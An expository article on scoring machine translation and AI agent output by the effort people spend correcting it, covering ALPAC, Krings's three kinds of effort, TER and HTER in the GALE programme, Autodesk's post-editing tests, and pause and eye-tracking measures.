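# Measuring AI agent output quality by the effort humans spend correcting it

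## What correction effort measures, and the first studies up to 2001

Correction effort is the work a person does to make a machine's draft fit for use. When it is used as a score, less effort means a better draft. Translation researchers developed the idea for machine translation, where a person checks and repairs the output before anyone publishes it. People now do much the same with the output of AI agents. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. An agent that works on software often delivers the result as a pull request, a proposed change to a software project, which a maintainer reviews and then merges or rejects. Somebody may have to fix the change before it is fit to merge, and that work can be timed.

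The obvious alternative to measuring correction effort is to compare the draft with a correct answer. That works for arithmetic but works badly for anything with many acceptable forms. In *Machine Translatability and Post-Editing Effort*, O'Brien (2004) had nine professional translators correct the same machine-translated German text, part of a software manual. They produced seven different versions of one sentence about the default structure of IBM's documentation. All nine fixed the phrase for "all IBM documentation", where the machine had put a plural "all" before a singular noun, but they did so in four different ways. If any one of the seven versions were the model answer, most of the translators would lose marks for a good sentence. Programs allow at least as much variation, since two programmers can fix the same fault in different files, with different logic, and both fixes can work.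 Two reports on the same question can also differ in nearly every sentence and both be sound.

Measuring the correction avoids this problem because nobody has to choose the right answer in advance. The editor turns the draft into an acceptable version, ideally one close to the original draft. The result is also in units that businesses care about. Hans Krings, whose experiments take up much of what follows, called effort "the key issue" in judging whether a machine translation system is practical.

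### Post-editing, light and full

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation until it is fit for use. *How to deal with errors in machine translation* (O'Brien, 2022) describes the steps: the editor has to understand the source sentence and the machine's proposal, spot the errors, decide on a repair and carry it out. The translation industry distinguishes two levels of post-editing, which differ in the quality they require. International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard 18587 (2017) defines light post-editing as aiming at a "merely comprehensible text", with no attempt to match human work, and full post-editing as aiming at a product comparable to a human translation.

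Guidelines from 2010 by TAUS, an industry association, are more concrete about light and full post-editing. At both levels, the editor must get the meaning right, without accidentally adding or omitting anything, and keep as much of the machine's output as possible. Full post-editing also requires correct grammar, punctuation and formatting. Light post-editing leaves purely stylistic faults alone.

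The same draft can therefore get two different scores. O'Brien gives a sentence in which teachers "could be training" to bring languages into "early learn settings". An editor following the light rules would probably leave both errors because the meaning is still clear, and the sentence would count as needing no correction. Under the full rules, it needs two edits. But most people would also call two quick word changes a light edit. The distinction is unclear because each level refers to both an amount of work and a quality of result, and the work needed to reach a given quality depends on the draft. Organisations also differ on which fixes they consider essential.

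ISO is revising the standard. According to Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, the revision keeps the two levels but lets the customer's specifications guide the choice between them. DIN (2026), the German standards body, released the draft for comment in September. The draft's title covers all "non-human translation output", which is broad enough to include text from language models.

### RAND and ALPAC

Post-editing is nearly as old as machine translation. Edmundson and Hays (1958), in *Research Methodology for Machine Translation*, describe how the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, translated Soviet physics and mathematics articles. An IBM 704 computer printed each Russian word beside a grammar code, a preferred English equivalent and some alternatives. The post-editor wrote in the number of a better alternative, or a new word, and marked the inflections, prepositions and word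 order needed to turn the list into English. The post-editor had to know English grammar well and understand the article's technical vocabulary but, as Koponen (2016) points out in *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?*, did not have to know Russian.

RAND's researchers then used the corrections to diagnose the machine's faults one by one. They counted how often editors preferred each English equivalent, listed the ones they preferred most first in the glossary, and chose what to analyse next partly by how quickly it would reduce the editor's work. A committee in Washington took up the separate question of whether the correcting was worth paying for.

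In 1966, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) concluded that post-editing was not worth the effort in time, quality or difficulty compared with human translation, according to Koponen's summary of the history. The evidence on time and difficulty comes largely from a small experiment in the National Academies' *Translation Versus Postediting of Machine Translation*, an appendix to the committee's report. Twenty-three translators each translated one excerpt from a Russian book on cybernetics and post-edited a machine translation of another, timing themselves. The mean speed was 8.7 words a minute for both tasks.

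Although the average speeds tied, the four fastest translators fell from 16.3 words a minute when translating to 10.4 when post-editing, while the four slowest rose from 5.3 to 8.5. Some convergence is expected whenever the extremes of a group are measured again. But the range across all the translators also narrowed, from 4.2 to 19.5 words a minute when translating to 3.9 to 12.7 when post-editing, and the draft slowed down translators who were fast without it.

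Eight translators found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, six saw no difference and one fell in between. Six of the eight who found it harder were in the faster half of the group. The translators' impressions did not always match their measured speed. The slowest translator found post-editing easier but was slower at it than at translating. Another, who was also slightly slower at post-editing, offered to do it regularly for a third of the normal rate.

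The experiment was modest, and the appendix describes its conclusions as tentative. Everyone post-edited the same excerpt, so if it was the harder of the two, post-editing would have looked slower than it was. The experiment also measured speed but not quality. For quality and cost, the committee relied on a comparison of two government sources in the National Academies' *Machine-Aided Translation at Mannheim and Luxembourg*, a chapter of the main report. Experts judged the Air Force's post-edited translations worse than those of the Joint Publications Research Service, which used human translators. The Air Force's translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words, while the Service charged $16 per thousand English words. However, the same chapter includes Air Force figures showing that in-house post-editing was faster than in-house translation.

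Still, the committee had substantial evidence. The National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation* reports that Georgetown University's project turned to post-editing in 1962, after eight years of work, and that the result took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more. These results applied to the systems of the early 1960s, and translators complained about the contorted syntax and the surplus of alternative words in their output. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, credits the committee's report with ending substantial American funding for some twenty years, although post-editing continued from the 1970s in the European institutions, the Pan-American Health Organization and some companies.

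### Krings and the three kinds of effort

ALPAC had asked its translators how long the work took and how hard it felt, but did not explain how the two were related. Krings gave an explanation in his postdoctoral thesis, submitted in German in 1994 and based on experiments he ran in 1989 and 1990. Most later work cites 2001 because the English edition, Krings and Koby's *Repairing Texts*, came out that year.

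He divided post-editing effort into three kinds, whose definitions Vieira (2015) quotes in *Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing of Machine Translation*. Temporal effort is "the time necessary to free machine-translated text of its deficiencies". Technical effort is the effort of physical operations such as deleting, inserting and reordering. Cognitive effort is the "type and extent" of the mental processes an editor must use to remedy a deficiency: noticing that something is wrong, working out what the source meant, and choosing a repair.

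Krings proposed that cognitive and technical effort together produce temporal effort. He treated cognitive effort as central because it also influences how many changes the editor makes. When an editor compares a sentence with the source, finds it correct and leaves it alone, the technical effort is zero, but the check still takes thought and time. A count of edits leaves out this work, and such sentences may make up most of a good draft.

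Editors think while they type, as Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie (2014) point out in *Cognitive Demand and Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing*. Sometimes the thinking doesn't affect the typing, sometimes it slows it a little, and sometimes it stops it. Subtracting typing time from total editing time therefore doesn't give the time spent thinking. Time and physical changes can be measured directly, but mental work has to be inferred from something else.

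Krings inferred it from think-aloud protocols, in which people say what they are thinking while doing a task and the researcher transcribes and codes their speech. His editors worked on instructional texts in German, English and French, with drafts from two commercial-era systems, SYSTRAN and METAL. Kittredge (2002), in his review *Krings, Hans P. (2001): Repairing Texts*, adds that the editors worked in pencil on printouts and that many commented again afterwards while listening to their recordings. Krings gave only some groups the source text, to test whether firms could save money by giving the job to staff who knew only one language.

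Krings used the transcripts to catalogue the editors' mental and physical steps. When editors had the source text, producing the new wording made up 43.5 percent of the steps and physically writing it down 15.2 percent. Dealing with the machine's version took 9.7 percent, evaluating the new version 9.5 percent and consulting the source 8.6 percent. Reference works and general matters made up most of the rest. These are shares of steps, not time, so they can't be converted into costs. But because Krings coded planning an edit separately from carrying it out, they do show that most of the steps leave no visible change in the text.

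He also found that cognitive effort was generally higher in post-editing than in translating from scratch, whatever the quality of the machine's output, and fell only when editors worked without the source text. Moorkens reports this in *Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation*, along with the main problem with having editors think aloud, which is that those who did not have to talk worked roughly 30 percent faster. Talking also led to more deletions and insertions, as O'Brien noted in 2004 when she decided against the technique. Thinking aloud therefore reveals cognitive effort but alters the other two quantities, time and physical changes. It also captures only conscious thought, and practised editors do much by habit. Later researchers turned to pauses in typing and to eye movements instead, although Vieira found that spoken protocols agreed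 fairly well with eye movements and with editors' own ratings.

Krings's division and a simple ratio he suggested both outlasted his method. The ratio is the average time to post-edit a sentence divided by the average time to translate it from scratch, so a value below 1 means the draft saved time. When O'Brien applied it to the first 40 sentences of her manual, eight came out above 1 and most of the others were between 0.6 and 1. A draft can therefore save time overall even if a fair number of its sentences would have been quicker to translate from scratch.

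### Two one-word errors

The kinds of effort can differ, as in this invented example. A German manual sets a pump's maximum pressure at 16 bar and tells the operator to run a test every week. The draft English translation reads, "Do not exceed 60 bar. Realise the test weekly." Each error takes a one-word edit to fix.

| | "Realise" becomes "Run" | "60" becomes "16" |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 1 | 1 |
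| Keystrokes to retype the word | 10 | 4 |
| Time to find and fix | 5 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Result if the editor misses it | An awkward sentence | A burst pump |

Anyone who reads English can spot the clumsy verb, but the wrong figure looks sensible, and an editor can detect it only by comparing it with the German. To catch such errors, the editor has to check every figure on the page, including the correct ones, and the 40 seconds represent the time this takes. Lacruz and colleagues draw a similar distinction between mechanical errors, which an editor can fix without looking at the source, and transfer errors, which require checking it. Their example of a transfer error is "Helen Monica helps", where an editor can't tell from the English alone who is helping whom.

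Word counts, keystroke counts and editing time don't measure the harm an error could do. The two faults are equal when counted in words, and the harmless one is larger when counted in keystrokes. Editing time ranks the dangerous error as larger, but only because that error happened to be harder to find. If the draft had said "1,600,000 bar", the editor would have caught it at a glance.

If the editor is in a hurry and skips the check, the correction shrinks from two edits to one, and from 45 seconds to 5. The draft looks nine times better when measured by editing time, but the manual goes to the customer with the incorrect figure of 60 bar.

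Measuring a draft's quality by the size of its correction means assuming that the editor finds every error, changes only what needs changing and keeps to the same standard throughout. Missed errors make the draft look better than it is. Changes made from taste make it look worse, and instructions do not reliably prevent them. O'Brien told her nine translators to make no unessential stylistic edits, but one of them still replaced the machine's German verb for "defines" with a synonym. A drifting standard is harder to detect, because an editor who grows more lenient halfway through a long document makes fewer edits and spends less time, just as they would if the second half of the draft were better.

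## 2005 to 2011: counting edits with the translation edit rate

In 2005, a large American research programme called Global Autonomous Language Exploitation (GALE) needed a way to score machine translations that would give comparable results from year to year. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded competing teams in the programme to turn Arabic and Chinese text and speech into English. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. *Edit Distance* (Przybocki, Sanders and Le, 2006), NIST's account of its preparations, explains why GALE chose to count edits. Earlier studies had shown roughly how many edits a translation could need and still be usable by military personnel as it stood. Nobody had shown anything similar for BLEU, the usual automatic score, which measures how many short word sequences in a draft also occur in human translations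 made in advance.

A count of edits measures what Krings called technical effort, but it also reflects the editors' tastes. GALE's researchers therefore had people decide what an acceptable translation would look like, and had a computer calculate the fewest edits needed to turn the draft into that translation.

### Calculating the rate

Snover, Dorr and colleagues, in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (2006), set out the calculation. The translation edit rate (TER) is the fewest edits that turn a draft into a reference translation, divided by the length of the reference:

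TER = number of edits ÷ average number of words in the reference translations

An edit can insert a word, delete a word, substitute one word for another, or move a run of neighbouring words. Moving ten words across the whole sentence counts as one edit, the same as moving one word by one place, a choice that Snover and colleagues admit "seems somewhat arbitrary". Punctuation marks count as words, and a wrong capital letter counts as an edit. When there are several references, the program compares the draft with each and keeps the lowest count. A lower rate is better, and zero means the draft matches a reference exactly.

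TER developed from the word error rate, the standard score in speech recognition, which has the same three single-word edits but no moves. A transcript has to follow the speaker's word order, but a translator can often put a phrase such as "this week" at either end of a sentence. *Fluency, Adequacy, or HTER?* (Snover, Madnani and colleagues, 2009) gives the lack of moves as one reason the word error rate suits translation badly.

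Allowing moves makes finding the smallest set of edits NP-complete, which means that no known method can solve the problem quickly for every long sentence. The program therefore approximates the answer in two stages.

1. It looks for useful moves with a greedy search, one that always takes the best immediate step without planning ahead. It tries the possible moves, makes the one that most reduces the number of single-word edits still needed, and repeats this until no move helps. The moved words must exactly match the reference words at their destination, and neither those reference words nor the moved words may already have a match where they stand.
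2. It then calculates the remaining insertions, deletions and substitutions exactly, using dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones.

For the dynamic programming, let D(i, j) be the fewest single-word edits that turn the first i words of the draft into the first j words of the reference. There are three ways to reach that point, and the program takes the cheapest:

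D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, and D(i−1, j−1) + c

The first option deletes a draft word, and the second inserts a reference word. The third pairs the two words, where c is 0 if they are the same and 1 if one has to replace the other. The program fills in a grid of these values, starting from two empty sentences, and the final cell gives the number of edits for the full sentences.

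The search for moves is greedy, so the total can be slightly above the true minimum. The program also makes moves that save only one single-word edit, which leaves the total unchanged because the move itself counts as one edit. Snover and colleagues kept these moves because they lined the words up more sensibly and often led to a slightly lower total later.

### A good draft with a bad score

Snover and colleagues illustrate the method with a news sentence. The reference is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times", which has 13 words. The draft is "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". The calculation below ignores capitalization.

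| Step | Start of the draft after the step | Single-word edits still needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | this week the Saudis denied information | 6 |
| Move "this week" to after "denied" | the Saudis denied this week information | 3 |
| Substitute "Saudi" for "the" and "Arabia" for "Saudis" | Saudi Arabia denied this week information | 1 |
| Insert "American" before "New York Times" | Saudi Arabia denied this week information | 0 |

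The move counts as one edit and removes the need for three. The two substitutions and the insertion bring the total to four edits, so the TER is 4 ÷ 13, or 31 percent.

That is a poor score for a draft that a newspaper reader would accept. The draft is fluent, arguably more so than the reference, and lacks only the word "American". The other three edits replace one good wording with another. The draft's BLEU score is also low, at 32.3 out of 100. A person asked to supply only what was missing would insert one word, which is 1 edit in 13, or about 8 percent.

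More references help, because one of them may happen to resemble the draft, but even four cover very few of the acceptable translations.

### Making a reference to fit the draft

The human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) avoids this problem by having a person write a new reference for each draft. Ideally, this reference would be the acceptable translation closest to the draft. To approximate it, an editor changes the draft until it is fluent and means the same as the original references. The program then counts the edits between the draft and the corrected version.

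Snover and colleagues' editors did not know Arabic. They inferred the meaning from the references, the surrounding sentences and their own knowledge of the world. One draft sentence about a forensic matter contained "the situation of the matter is linked to the dead bodies". An editor changed this to "the matter is linked to the condition of the dead bodies", which takes one move and one substitution. Both references had only "the bodies", so TER would have counted the word "dead" as an edit. The editor was right to keep it because the Arabic meant "dead bodies".

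The computer still counts the edits. HTER compares two finished texts, without any record of how the editor got from one to the other, so the score doesn't change if an editor deletes a phrase and then types it in again.

The formula counts edits using the corrected version but divides them by the length of the original references. Otherwise, as Snover and colleagues point out, "crafty annotators" could lower the rate by writing longer sentences.

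### The 2006 experiment

To test HTER, Snover and colleagues took 100 Arabic sentences from NIST's 2004 translation evaluation, with English drafts from two systems, one among the best in that evaluation and one among the weaker. Each sentence had four reference translations. Two people had already rated every draft for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the content it conveyed. Four native English speakers corrected the drafts, with two working on each, and took an average of 3 to 7 minutes a sentence.

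The edit rate fell by about a third when the program counted against the corrected versions.

| Edits per 100 reference words | TER with four references | HTER |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Deletions | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| Substitutions | 25.8 | 14.6 |
| Moves | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Total | 49.6 | 33.5 |

Substitutions account for most of the drop, presumably because editors accepted synonyms that the program had counted as errors. The better system's rate also fell more, from 46.0 to 27.2, while the weaker system's fell from 53.2 to 39.7, so the gap between them widened from 7.2 points to 12.5. Ordinary references had added edits that neither draft needed, which hid part of the difference in quality.

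HTER also agreed with the human ratings better than the automatic scores did. Its correlation with the average of the two judges was 0.630, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation was 0.550 for METEOR, an automatic score that also matches different forms of the same word, 0.539 for TER with four references, and 0.391 for BLEU with four references. The two judges' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.478.

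The count of edits correlated with the judges' average rating at 0.630, while individual judges correlated with each other at 0.478. The first figure can be higher because a single rating reflects the judge's leniency, attention and priorities as well as the quality of the draft. Averaging two ratings cancels some of these personal differences and gives a steadier estimate of quality.

HTER's correlations with the individual judges were 0.506 and 0.575. If the two judges' ratings are about equally spread out, those figures already fix the correlation with the average:

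(0.506 + 0.575) ÷ √(2 × (1 + 0.478)) ≈ 0.63

So the fairer comparison is between 0.478 and the two lower figures. HTER predicted a judge's rating somewhat better than the other judge did. The lead is small, because with 200 drafts each correlation has a sampling error of roughly 0.05, and 0.506 is only 0.028 above 0.478.

Judges also agreed poorly in a large 2007 evaluation. *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2010) reports their agreement on the kappa scale, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Different judges reached 0.23 for adequacy and 0.25 for fluency, and even the same judge rating the same draft twice reached only 0.47 and 0.54. One source of disagreement is a long sentence that is right except for a missing "not". Some judges will say that it conveys most of the meaning and others that it conveys none. An editor can put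 the "not" back without settling that question.

### Coaching the editors

Snover and colleagues taught the people correcting the drafts which changes the program counts and coached them to keep the count low. During training, these editors compared tricks for getting lower scores. The editing software displayed a running count of the edits.

Editors were coached because they would otherwise do whatever was easiest, which for a garbled draft is often to copy out one of the references. The result is a good sentence, but it is far from the draft. Snover and colleagues warn that the scores are then much higher and no longer correspond to the fewest edits that would have been enough.

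*Management of Large Annotation Projects Involving Multiple Human Judges* (Glenn, Strassel and colleagues, 2008) describes a GALE draft that read "The in" where the reference had "OK, very nice". Changing the draft to match the reference takes three edits, ignoring punctuation. Trained editors looked for the shortest phrase with the same meaning, such as "Nice", which takes only two edits even though the draft is just as useless.

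The standard of English was also lower than a publisher would want. NIST's *Post Editing Guidelines For BOLT Machine Translation Evaluation* (2014), written for a later programme that kept the method, tells editors to correct the meaning "in as few edits as possible". In one example, about a company's rising stock, editors should leave the phrase "by six% to twenty-two dollars and fifty cents" unchanged.

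Coaching makes HTER a better measure of the draft but a worse measure of the editor's effort. Finding the smallest repair takes more thought than making an obvious one, so a conscientious editor can spend longer on a sentence and produce a lower score. In Snover and colleagues' earlier pilot studies, more experienced editors cut the edit rate by 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for newer editors, who were also under pressure not to spend more than five minutes on a sentence.

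Editing speeds in GALE also suggest that a GALE score is a poor guide to the time an ordinary post-editor would need. *Linguistic Resources in Support of Various Evaluation Metrics* (Cieri, Strassel and colleagues, 2007) reports that new editors managed 3 to 4 words a minute and experienced ones 7 or more. ALPAC's post-editors had averaged 8.7. The comparison is rough because the texts and tasks were different.

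### What the first editors missed

Snover and colleagues then had other editors, who did not see the machine's drafts, check every corrected sentence for fluency and meaning. These editors changed an average of 0.63 words per sentence, almost always to fix small oversights such as errors in verb tense or subject-verb agreement.

The check raised the average HTER, because the first editors "had typically erred in favor of the system output", leaving faults in place. A 25-word sentence with an HTER of 33.5 percent needs about eight edits, so 0.63 edits is roughly one in thirteen of those needed.

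This is under-correction, and it was easy to see because the checkers read the English without the draft beside it. The cause is less clear. The editors may have left faults in place because they had just learned to leave words alone wherever they could, and the running count encouraged this. They may also have stopped noticing faults after working closely on the text, an effect that later researchers studied separately. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no group of uncoached editors whose work went through the same check.

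### NIST's tests of agreement

If different editors reach very different counts on the same draft, the score reflects the editor as much as the machine. Before GALE's first evaluation, Przybocki and colleagues tested whether editors' counts varied this much. Five volunteers (four NIST scientists and a high-school English teacher) each corrected three systems' draft translations of the same ten Arabic news articles.

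The five scores ranged from 25.1 to 27.9 percent on the best system's drafts, from 38.3 to 45.3 percent on the middle system's, and from 41.4 to 50.7 percent on the worst system's. Editors have more to repair in a bad draft and more ways to repair it, which Przybocki and colleagues called "more room for clever editing".

All five editors' scores put the three systems in the same order. But one editor's score for the middle system, 45.3, was higher than another's for the worst system, 41.4. If those two editors had each handled only that one system, the worst system would have ranked above the middle one. An evaluation therefore has to spread its editors across all the systems it compares, as GALE's evaluation later did.

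In a further test, twelve new or returning volunteers edited two systems' translations of Chinese news, and NIST could use the results of ten. The researchers compared the edit counts with their own careful ratings of how well each draft conveyed the meaning. The average correlation with these ratings was 0.831 for the edit counts, 0.789 for METEOR and 0.764 for BLEU. Przybocki and colleagues saw only "the suggestion of significance" in the edit counts' lead, a reasonable caution with ten editors. These correlations are not comparable with Snover and colleagues' 0.630, which came from different texts and ratings.

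The volunteers edited between 530 and 830 words an hour, and the slowest found the work very burdensome. NIST cut the load for the Chinese test to ten documents per editor, a third of what each editor had done for the Arabic test.

### HTER in GALE

The GALE programme's continuation depended partly on its systems reaching fixed "go/no-go" targets, according to *Explicit and Implicit Requirements of Technology Evaluations* (Friedman, Strassel and Glenn, 2008). DARPA expressed these targets as accuracy, which is 100 minus HTER. *Rosetta* (Roukos, 2006), a set of slides from the team led by IBM, gives the targets as 75 percent for text and 65 percent for speech in the first year, rising to 95 percent for both in the fifth.

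The targets also covered consistency. According to *HTER* (2008), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, 90 percent of the translated material had to reach the target in the programme's second phase. The target for newswire was 80 percent for Arabic and 75 percent for Chinese, and the Chinese results were disappointing even against the lower figure.

HTER varied widely with the kind of text. *Identifying Common Challenges for Human and Machine Translation* (Friedman and Strassel, 2008) reports average HTERs of 23.5 for newswire, 25.9 for broadcast news, 27.7 for web text and 33.1 for broadcast conversation. The broadcast figures include errors from the speech recognition software that transcribed the audio, as well as translation errors.

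The Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania managed the editing for the evaluation. In the second phase, which Glenn and colleagues describe, the consortium recruited people with training in copy-editing, proofreading, journalism or creative writing, tested them on ten sentences, trained them and tested them again. Thirty-six editors then worked through 390,000 words of drafts. Four people handled every draft, which brought the total to 1.56 million words. Each 1,200 words took about three hours.

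The references were expensive too. The editors knew the original's meaning only from the reference, so a mistake in it could have made the score wrong. Friedman and colleagues report that at least six people worked in turn on each reference, which cost about ten times as much as the translations the teams used to train their systems. Where the original was ambiguous, the reference listed the alternatives so that a system would not lose marks for a reasonable reading.

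Two editors corrected each draft independently, and another editor then reviewed each version. Unlike the checkers in the 2006 experiment, these reviewers also had to reduce the number of edits where they could. On the IBM team's newswire, Roukos's slides show the average HTER falling from 21.2 after the first editing to 19.8 after the review, whereas a review in 2006 had raised the score. Whether a review raised or lowered the score depended on what the reviewers could see and what their instructions told them to look for.

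For each segment, roughly a sentence, GALE then kept whichever of the two final versions had the lower score. That brought the IBM team's figure down again, to 16.5. Denkowski and Lavie reason that HTER is by definition a minimum, so the lowest count is the best estimate of it. This works as long as both versions are fully correct. But a version can have fewer edits either because the editor found a simpler correction or because the editor and the reviewer both missed an error, and in the second case the rule keeps the version with the error.

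IBM's own check shows how much the editing procedure affected the scores. Its staff re-edited 18 Arabic news documents that the consortium's editors had already scored. The consortium's HTERs for the three teams were between 19 and 21 percent, while IBM's were between 33 and 34, about 65 percent higher for the same drafts. All three teams would meet the first-year target of 75 percent accuracy with the consortium's editors and miss it with IBM's. The teams ranked in the same order both times, although the top two were almost level in IBM's scores. HTER is therefore most useful for comparing systems whose output the same group of editors has corrected in the same way. A score such as 20 percent means little without a description of the editing.

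### Cheaper editors and equal edits

Few research groups could afford this process. In *Predicting Human-Targeted Translation Edit Rate via Untrained Human Annotators*, Zaidan and Callison-Burch (2010) paid untrained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to do the editing. About 500 workers edited 2,153 segments from GALE, with five people on each segment, for a total of around $300. Some of the work was poor, and the behaviours the paper lists to screen out include leaving the draft untouched and copying the reference. An untouched draft has an HTER of zero, so GALE's rule of keeping the lowest score would have selected it over any edited version.

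They instead compared a sample of each worker's edit counts with those of GALE's professional editors and used the comparison to weight the rest of that worker's counts. The weighted counts predicted which documents had the highest and lowest professional HTERs significantly better than TER did. Cheap editing was therefore good enough for finding a system's weakest documents, provided that some professional editing was available to check it against. HTER became by far the most widely used measure of its type, although Graham, Baldwin and colleagues later questioned its use as a gold standard in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*

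HTER counts every edit equally, a limitation that no amount of training removes. In their 2009 paper, Snover and colleagues observed that it does not distinguish between a wrong name and a missing "the". They built a version of TER with adjustable weights and had a computer find the weights that best reproduced each kind of human judgment. For adequacy ratings, a missing word had a weight of 1.42, almost eight times the 0.18 for a surplus word. For HTER, the two weights were nearly equal, at 0.76 and 0.84. Moving a phrase had a weight of 0.19 for adequacy and 1.07 for HTER.

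Some of the contrast may come from the drafts, because the adequacy ratings were for older, weaker systems. Still, the contrast makes sense, because readers can usually skip a surplus word or untangle an odd word order, but they can't recover a missing fact. Denkowski and Lavie add that fixing a missing negation often takes only one inserted word, so it can add no more to the edit count than fixing a missing article.

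## 2009 to 2017: edits, time and thought come apart

HTER doesn't measure how long the editor took or what the editor found hard. To learn that, researchers have to record people at work. Companies had a reason to do this because they paid the translators and wanted to know how much of that money machine drafts would save.

### Autodesk's two-day test

Autodesk, a software company, was translating its products from English into as many as twenty languages. In *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Plitt and Masselot (2010) measured how much time its translators would save by correcting drafts from a statistical system. Statistical systems learn from existing translations which phrases tend to correspond. Plitt and Masselot trained the open-source program Moses on Autodesk's own translations up to the end of 2008 and picked test sentences at random from the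 new text of 2009. Twelve professional translators, three each for French, Italian, German and Spanish, first translated some texts from scratch and then post-edited drafts of others, while the editing program timed every sentence.

The drafts made every translator faster, increasing their words per hour by 20 to 131 percent. The average gain was 74 percent, so the same text took 43 percent less time (1 − 1 ÷ 1.74 = 0.43). Slower translators gained more than faster ones. ALPAC's translators showed a similar pattern in the 1960s, except that the fastest of them slowed down when they post-edited.

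Autodesk's quality reviewers then checked samples without knowing which texts had started as machine drafts. They rated every sample fit to publish but, to Plitt and Masselot's surprise, flagged more mistakes in the texts translated from scratch.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Everyone translated first and post-edited second, so some of the extra speed may have come from getting used to the program and the products. Plitt and Masselot removed the 1.6 percent of sentences that took more than five minutes each, because they found nothing in the text to explain the delay. Some of these sentences took up to three hours, and together they made up 22 percent of all recorded time. Plitt and Masselot also discarded the work of one translator who had chosen not to correct misplaced formatting tags in the drafts, since skipping those errors saved time and would have made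 post-editing look faster.

Among the eleven post-editors, speed had no clear relation to the number of changes made, and the one who changed the most was also the fastest. This comparison is between people, so we can learn little from it about whether a heavily edited sentence takes longer than a lightly edited one. But it does mean a company can't work out how long someone spent on a job from the number of edits.

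Some other researchers found no significant gain. Koponen's 2016 survey cites García (2010), who tested trainee translators, and Carl and colleagues (2011), whose editors had no experience with post-editing or the software. Inexperience may be part of the reason, but Guerberof Arenas (2014) found no significant difference in speed between experienced and novice post-editors. Another likely reason is the quality of the draft, since Autodesk's system was trained on years of Autodesk manuals and was translating more of them. Koponen concludes that gains depend partly on whether the system is geared to the kind of text.

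### Counting pauses

Autodesk's program divided the time spent on each sentence into keyboard time and pause time. Gaps of less than a second between keystrokes counted as keyboard time, and longer gaps counted as pause time. Keyboard time was only 19 percent of the total in translation and 10 percent in post-editing. The drafts cut keyboard time by 70 percent and pause time by 31 percent. Because pauses took up most of the time, the drafts saved about 25 seconds of pauses for every 100 seconds of translating, compared with about 13 seconds of typing.

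Researchers get such figures from a keystroke log, a timed record of every key press. The log records technical effort exactly, including words the editor types and then deletes, which HTER misses. It shows much less about thought, because a 20-second gap looks the same whether the editor is puzzling over a verb, checking a dictionary or answering the phone.

Researchers therefore tried to find a pattern of pauses that goes with hard thinking. Lacruz and colleagues define three ratios:

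Pause ratio = total time in pauses ÷ total editing time

Pause-to-word ratio = number of pauses ÷ number of words

Average pause ratio = average time per pause ÷ average time per word

O'Brien tested the pause ratio in 2006 and found no conclusive link between it and features of the source text that usually cause trouble for machine translation. In 2012, Lacruz, Shreve and Angelone studied one editor closely and suggested a reason. Difficult edits came with clusters of short pauses, which add little to the total pause time. In 2014, Lacruz and Shreve found that demanding sentences had a high pause-to-word ratio and a low average pause ratio.

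Two invented 20-word sentences each take 60 seconds to edit, including 40 seconds of pauses. In sentence A, the editor pauses twice, for 20 seconds each time. In sentence B, the editor pauses eight times for 4.5 seconds each and eight times for half a second each. The ratios also depend on the threshold, the shortest gap that counts as a pause.

| Sentence and threshold | Pauses | Pause ratio | Pause-to-word ratio | Average pause ratio |
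|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.3 or 1 second | 2 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 6.67 |
| B, 0.3 seconds | 16 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| B, 1 second | 8 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.50 |

With the lower threshold, the pause ratio is the same for both sentences, but the other two ratios each differ by a factor of eight. B is the harder sentence according to Lacruz and Shreve's findings. Those two ratios are not independent evidence, however, because the average pause ratio is by definition the pause ratio divided by the pause-to-word ratio. Pauses fill most of the time in nearly all post-editing, so the pause ratio varies little and the average pause ratio is roughly the reciprocal of the pause-to-word ratio.

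Raising the threshold to one second halves B's pause-to-word ratio. Lacruz and colleagues measured the threshold's effect in practice by having five master's students correct English drafts of Spanish talks and calculating the ratio at four thresholds. The average ratio was 0.71 at 200 milliseconds, 0.58 at 300, 0.50 at 400 and 0.43 at 500. They chose 300 because gaps near 200 milliseconds can be ordinary typing. The four versions correlated with one another at 0.90 or higher, so the choice of threshold hardly changes which sentences look hard. But ratios from different teams can be compared only if the teams used the same threshold.

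The students' pause-to-word ratios correlated with HTER at 0.75 and with their own ratings of the drafts at −0.71 (higher ratings meant better drafts). These correlations are strong partly because people tend to pause between edits. A sentence that needs many changes therefore tends to have many pauses, even if the changes are easy.

The number of errors that required checking the source text correlated somewhat more strongly with pauses (0.56) than the number an editor could fix from the English alone (0.43). The total number of errors had a stronger correlation than either (0.65). These counts include only errors the students corrected, so they exclude hard-to-spot errors that the students missed.

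### Eye movements, spoken thoughts and ratings

An eye tracker records fixations, which are moments when the eye rests on one spot, usually for about a quarter of a second. Researchers count fixations and measure how long they last, on the assumption that people think about what they are looking at while they look at it. Unlike a keystroke log, an eye tracker also records the reading of sentences that the editor leaves unchanged. But it can't show what the reader is thinking, and it makes the working conditions less natural.

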